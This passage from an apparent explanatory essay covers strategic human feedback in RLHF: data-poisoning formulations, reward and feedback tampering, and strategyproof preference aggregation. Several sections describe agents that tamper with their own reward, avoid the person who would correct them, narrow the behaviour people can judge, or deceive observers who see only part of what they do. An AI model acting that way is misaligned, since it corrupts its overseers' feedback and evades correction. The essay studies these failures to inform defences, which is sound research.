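where θ\* is now the attacker's target. The second term keeps the changes small, so that they are harder to notice, whereas an ordinary teacher usually wants to keep the number of examples small. Nika and colleagues give a similar formulation for preference data. Their attacker adds as few comparisons as possible to an existing set, while ensuring that the trained policy is within a chosen distance of the target policy.

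They compare RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Both methods can keep the trained policy close to a reference policy, such as the model before this training. The results suggest that the further the attacker's target is from the reference policy, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference compared with RLHF.

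Checking whether answers are true would not separate helpful people from hostile ones. It would remove the well-meant lie about 3 gravel steps, but a hostile person can also do harm by telling only some of the truth, such as that 3 gravel steps are better than 1 mud step. This true answer moves the estimate from 11 to 11.5, further from the true ratio, and without the other answer the robot cannot reach 6. Zhu and colleagues suggest also using the theory for defence, by calculating which parts of the data an attacker would most likely change and having analysts check those first.

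### When the agent determines what people judge

In all these examples, the questions are fixed in advance. In *online reward modelling*, people judge the agent's recent behaviour, and their judgements update the reward model. The agent then trains on the new reward and produces more behaviour to judge, so its actions affect the feedback it will receive.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward function that people intend from the one that the agent's training system uses. In *feedback tampering*, the agent inappropriately influences how people's feedback trains or updates the reward function in use. The paper examines when an agent has an *instrumental goal* to do this, meaning that it can tamper and would get more reward by doing so.

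Their example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The person wants a = 1 and b = −1, but the system initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the person's tile, the person corrects both numbers. Two other tiles let the agent itself switch the numbers between −1 and 1. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the correct reward is 0, but an agent that has set both numbers to 1 receives 2. The best strategy depends on what the agent maximises.

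| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will receive, whatever function produces it | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward according to its current function, allowing for the effect of updates on its later actions | Avoids the person and the two tiles, and collects rocks |
| Reward according to its current function, ignoring that updates will change its later actions | Doesn't avoid the person, and collects diamonds after the correction |
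| The intended reward, which it doesn't know and infers from the person's input | Visits the person as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The reward function that would result if it followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the person would ask for diamonds, and collects them |

The last two designs are examples of *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the agent can't change the reward function it expects to infer. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent that infers the intended reward can have no instrumental goal concerning the person's data except to make them more informative. The result assumes that the data don't directly affect the environment, reveal nothing about how the environment will change, and don't enter into the reward.

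Even then, an agent might get its information in undesirable ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the person. Its designers also have to specify how people's answers depend on what those people want, because the agent can't learn this from the data alone. If the designers assume that people answer honestly, a strategic answer will mislead the agent just as it misled the literal robot. The agent may also ignore a valid correction if it wrongly judges the correction uninformative.

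### What nobody gets to judge

An agent can affect what it learns by narrowing the range of behaviour that people see, as well as by tampering with the person or the reward function. The argument that follows is an inference from Larian and colleagues' theorem about a single environment. Everitt and colleagues do not prove it.

Suppose the robot that overestimates the penalty for ice could walk on ice but never does because of that estimate. People then only compare walks on gravel and mud, so no truthful answer can correct the estimate, just as in an environment without ice. A false answer doesn't help either, because it only reverses a preference between walks that contain no ice.

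Narrowing that is less extreme still slows teaching. If only one pair of walks in a hundred reveals anything about ice, people must give about a hundred times as many answers for the robot to learn the ice penalty equally well. A strategic person might overpraise the few walks on ice so that the robot shows more of them, but this works only while the robot still shows some.

The limit applies when people can judge only what the agent shows them and the reward has a separate weight for each feature. A person who can demonstrate a walk on ice, or ask the robot to take one, can still teach the penalty for ice. Designers can also teach it by making the robot explore or by adding comparisons from another source. If the reward model treats ice and mud as similar, feedback about mud might change its estimate for ice, though not necessarily in the right direction.

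The robot in this example avoids ice only because of its own early estimate and isn't hiding anything. An agent that tries to infer the intended reward would have a reason to test the ice if the information justified doing so, whereas one that maximises the reward it currently receives might not.

People may also see only part of what an agent does. The paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that RLHF can then fail in two ways, one of which is deception. For example, if a robot crosses the mud out of sight, an honest person may judge it as though it had gone round.

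### Several people who each steer

When several people give feedback and want different things, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a robot asks two people for the right ratio of mud to gravel penalties, accepts any number from 2 to 20 and uses the average. One person wants 4 and the other 8. If both are honest, the robot uses 6. But the first can say 2 to pull the average down, and the second can then say 14 to bring it up to 8. The first can't go lower, so the second gets the ratio they want.

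A median removes this incentive. If three people want 4, 5 and 8, the median is 5. It stays at 5 if the person who wants 8 says 20, or if the person who wants 4 says 2.

Comparisons create similar incentives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that RLHF can implicitly combine preferences through a *Borda count*, which gives an answer one point for each alternative that a person ranks below it. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. First place earns 2 points and second place earns 1, so A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two people who prefer B falsely rank C above A, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

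*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem for k people who each compare n given pairs of trajectories. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector of length at most B, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic person answers as though they had different weights. The goal is to find the policy with the highest *welfare*, the average of everyone's true expected reward. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can increase their own expected reward by misreporting, whatever the others do.

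In their first example, one person cares only about the first of two features, and the other only about the second. Option a scores ½ on both features, and option b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both people are honest, a method that maximises total reward chooses a, and each gets ½. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the method chooses b, which gives them ¾ and the other person nothing.

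A single strategic person can do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, the existing method Pessimistic Social Welfare can, in the worst case and with enough data, choose a policy whose welfare is at most ε when the optimum is at least BL − 2ε, where L is the greatest length of a feature vector.

In their construction for eleven people, with B and L equal to 1, ten people would each gain about 0.1 from option a, and the eleventh would gain 0.01 from option b. Option b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh person claims to care about that feature as much as the method allows, b appears slightly better than a, and the total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01.

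The proof adds up people's rewards, but the paper defines welfare as their average, which makes the optimum only about BL/k. More importantly, the ten honest people's combined preferences are only about as strong as the one lie. If each of them gained 0.2 from option a, no single person could overturn the choice. The proposition therefore shows only that one person in k can ruin the result in some cases.

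### The price of making honesty the best policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof method has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least (k − 1)/k, in examples where the best possible welfare is close to 1. In the worst case, such a method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the optimal welfare, however much data it has.

Suppose ten people are choosing where to have lunch. Each has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others, and all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice gives a total of 9.9, but a method that always follows one person's preferences gives a total of 1, even if that person is picked at random.

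The proof turns elections into RLHF problems by making each candidate an action with its own feature. A strategyproof RLHF method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule must always follow one particular voter if at least three candidates can win. By a related theorem, strategyproof rules that use chance can only mix rules that follow one voter with rules that choose between two fixed candidates, and both do badly in the worst case. One step of the deterministic proof assumes at least four people, but it actually needs four candidates.

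To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature counts policies can achieve fill a *hyperrectangle*, so a policy can set each feature's average count anywhere within its range without affecting the others. The lunch example violates this assumption because choosing one place means not choosing another.

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs method first estimates each person's weights from their answers, with a range of plausible values around each estimate. It then takes the median weight across people for each feature separately and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges. With exact knowledge of the reported weights, the method would be fully strategyproof. A person who likes a feature can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, and pretending to dislike the feature can only hurt them.

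With estimated weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, person i gains no more from misreporting than

C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and d is the number of features. The number κᵢ is large if some policy relies on features that person i's comparisons hardly cover. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that people can't change κᵢ through their answers, because it depends only on which pairs they see. An agent that narrows the behaviour on show would therefore weaken this guarantee too.

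If everyone is honest, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ welfare falls short of the optimum by at most

C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × κ\*,

where κ\* measures how well the comparisons cover the optimal policy, for the person whose comparisons cover it worst. The same bound holds if people follow any strategy that is at least as good for them as every alternative, whatever the others do. The second term grows with the number of people. Ignoring logarithms, going from 10 people to 100 requires each of them to answer 100 times as many comparisons to keep this term the same.

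The first term should shrink as more people take part, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average. That assumption holds if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose a single feature can range from −1 to 1, 70% of people give it a weight of −0.1, and 30% give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.23, so welfare is highest when the feature is at 1. But the median weight is −0.1, so the method sets the feature to −1, however many people take part and however much data they provide. The bound therefore needs an extra assumption that keeps the median close to the average.

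Another approach is to pay people in a way that rewards honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can draw out truthful judgements even when nobody can immediately check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

### Counting votes instead of strengths

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They prove that a method is strategyproof if it settles each query by a vote in which more support for an answer never makes that answer less likely. In one version, the *random dictatorship*, the system answers each query as a randomly chosen person would.

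Ordinary RLHF comes close to this under certain conditions. If training and use draw queries from the same distribution, a model that chooses answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities has the same average effect on people's welfare as copying a randomly chosen labeller on each query. Suppose there is only one query, and seven of ten people prefer answer A to answer B. If they never make mistakes, the model chooses A 70% of the time. If one of the seven lied, the model would choose A only 60% of the time, which is worse for that person.

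When answers are noisy, people again have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers A might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but can make the model favour A more by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF therefore becomes strategyproof only in the limit where people's choices are free of error. This is consistent with the earlier examples, in which the method looks for the single policy with the highest estimated welfare and a small change in the reported weights can reverse its decision.

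Voting ignores how strongly people feel, which can lower welfare. In the example with the 70% majority, a random dictatorship sets the feature to −1 70% of the time and to 1 the rest of the time. Average welfare is then −0.09, when 0.23 is possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do relative to the optimum if policies can vary in at least two dimensions and the measure of welfare counts more than one person.

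They found no such extreme losses in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models, because minorities with strong preferences rarely faced majorities with weak ones. But in the language-model data, which came from 2,387 people, RLHF, the random dictatorship and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random.

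A designer can prevent this by requiring a minimum level of welfare for everyone, though this lowers the average. The method then gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that this version is strategyproof, and it seems to give people a new reason to overstate how much a policy would harm them.
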